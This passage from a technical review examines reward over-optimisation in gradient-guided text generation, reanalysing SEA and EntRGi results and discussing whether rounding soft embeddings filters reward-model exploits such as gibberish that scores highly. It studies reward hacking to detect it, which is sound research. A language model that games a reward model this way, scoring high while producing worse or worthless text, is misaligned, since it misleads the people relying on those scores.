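|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 3.91 | 90.45% | 93.21% | 91.31% |
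| Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 70.69% | 73.45% | 66.15% |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 73.03% | 75.39% | 69.25% |
| Best-of-128 | 3.86 | 74.62% | 75.77% | 70.96% |
| Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 74.81% | 75.58% | 71.15% |

SEA won far more often than best-of-128 at about the same divergence, and the paper concludes that SEA's reward hacking is no more severe. The win rates are good evidence that the judges preferred SEA's text, since all three judges agree and none of them guided the optimisation.

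These results may be weak evidence about other kinds of request, however. The paper doesn't specify the prompts or the competing responses, but several of the percentages match whole numbers out of 520, the number of harmful requests in AdvBench. If the test used those requests, a judge could prefer SEA's responses mainly because they refuse. That preference would not rule out a loss of helpfulness like the one Lin and Zhang found on ordinary prompts.

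The divergences are harder to interpret. The best-of-N figures match a standard formula for the divergence over a whole response, which depends only on N. For SEA, the paper plots the divergence at each position in one example, where it is around 5 at most positions and close to 8 near the end. Over about 50 positions, the total would be in the hundreds, so SEA's 3.91 may be an average per position, which would not be comparable with the other figures. Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. They found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they note that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

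A more direct test would be to vary the number of SEA's optimisation steps and plot the judges' ratings against the reward. If the reward kept rising while the ratings fell, SEA would be over-optimising, regardless of how far it had moved from the original model.

### More gradient steps in EntRGi

Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi, their method for diffusion language models, by varying the number of gradient updates before each token from one to five and scoring the finished text with both the guiding reward model and a separate judge. They report that the judge's score collapses beyond four updates, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation.

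Their raw scores show a much smaller effect. The table averages them over three sizes of reward model. The reward is the average over all four responses per prompt, and the judge's scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Updates | RewardBench-2 reward | Judge | JudgeBench reward | Judge | RM-Bench reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 1.82 | 3.96 | 5.32 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 4.27 | 2.01 | 3.96 | 5.47 | 4.11 |
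| 3 | 4.87 | 4.26 | 2.18 | 4.02 | 5.57 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 4.87 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 3.96 | 5.74 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 4.31 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 5.50 | 4.03 |

The judge's score dropped most clearly on RM-Bench, where it fell by 0.08 to 0.10 between four and five updates with each of the three reward models. The average reward fell too, so this looks more like optimisation becoming unstable than a reward model being exploited. The JudgeBench results look more like exploitation between three and four updates, as the reward rose by 0.12 while the judge's score fell by 0.06, but a difference that small could be noise. On RewardBench-2, both scores were highest at five updates.

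The reward rose by 0.18 to 0.74 points between one and five updates, and this gain survived in real text, but the judge's score changed by no more than 0.05. The judge's score might also hide a decline in correctness, because it averages answers to five questions and only one of them is about correctness. If correctness fell by half a point and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 0.1.

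### Which checks separate the two losses?

Measuring the share of the reward gain that survives rounding requires using the same reward model before and after rounding. Measuring the second loss requires scoring the same text with a different scorer. Each alternative scorer also fails to detect some flaws in the text.

Scoring the saved texts with a second reward model takes little compute. It helps most when the second model's errors differ from the first's, as they did for two of the process reward models. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into solutions, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average and Skywork-7B's by only 0.15. When they deleted the question, Skywork-7B's score fell by 0.20 and Qwen's by 0.07. But reward models trained on similar data often share errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reduces reward hacking without eliminating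 it.

Task accuracy is harder to inflate because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the text. Measuring it requires enough questions with checkable answers, as the MATH results show. Human and model judges can assess any response, but they can mistake a confident or elaborate answer for a correct one. Gao and colleagues point out that even human labels can differ from what people actually want, a difference their gold model could not capture.

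Fluency checks catch little besides garbled text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model trained on these scores apologised persistently until training collapsed. A perplexity limit would not have prevented this, because apologies are fluent.

Rephrasing the text is another useful check. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase solutions while preserving their mathematical content, then rescored them with Skywork-1.5B. On new problems, reinforcement learning had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on the wording. For ordinary solutions, rephrasing changed Skywork-7B's score by only 0.02 on average. The remaining 57% of the gain isn't necessarily real improvement, because rephrasing doesn't correct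 wrong reasoning.

### Does rounding filter out exploits?

Rounding might reduce the second loss by removing exploits that work only at embeddings between real tokens. On the curve $r(e)$, for example, the blend scores 1 and both tokens score 0, so rounding removes the whole reward. If so, a low surviving share would be partly good, because some of the lost reward never reflected better text.

Some evidence suggests that a reward that survives rounding does mean better text. A single free vector raised Skywork-1.5B's reward substantially, while a single real token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289. In Wen and colleagues' image experiment, images generated from real-token descriptions also scored higher than those generated from free vectors when scored with a different model.

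But rounding removes useful changes along with harmful ones. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) adjusts the embeddings of a prompt to make a language model's continuations less toxic. In every trial, the adjusted embeddings decoded to exactly the original prompt. Rounding would therefore have erased the whole benefit, even though it wasn't an exploit.

The filter also misses exploits made of real tokens. Skywork-1.5B's score of 0.954 is one example. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found others without using gradients. They produced text that people would recognise as gibberish, decoded and retokenised it, and scored it with a leading reward model. Text from two versions of their method averaged 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for answers by GPT-5 and −3.42 for random tokens. The result shows that worthless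 text can get a high text reward. It doesn't show how often an exploit found with soft tokens survives rounding, because their search worked on real tokens from the start.

Methods that score real text during the search probably benefit least from any filtering by rounding, because an exploit that remains after hundreds of these scores already works in real text.

Researchers could test directly whether rounding removes most exploits by comparing the accuracy or human ratings of gradient-method and best-of-N responses that have the same prompt and text reward. If it does, the two sets of responses should be about equally good. If the gradient method's responses are worse, some exploits are surviving rounding. SEA's published averages can't settle this, because its rewards are well above best-of-64's on both mathematics sets.
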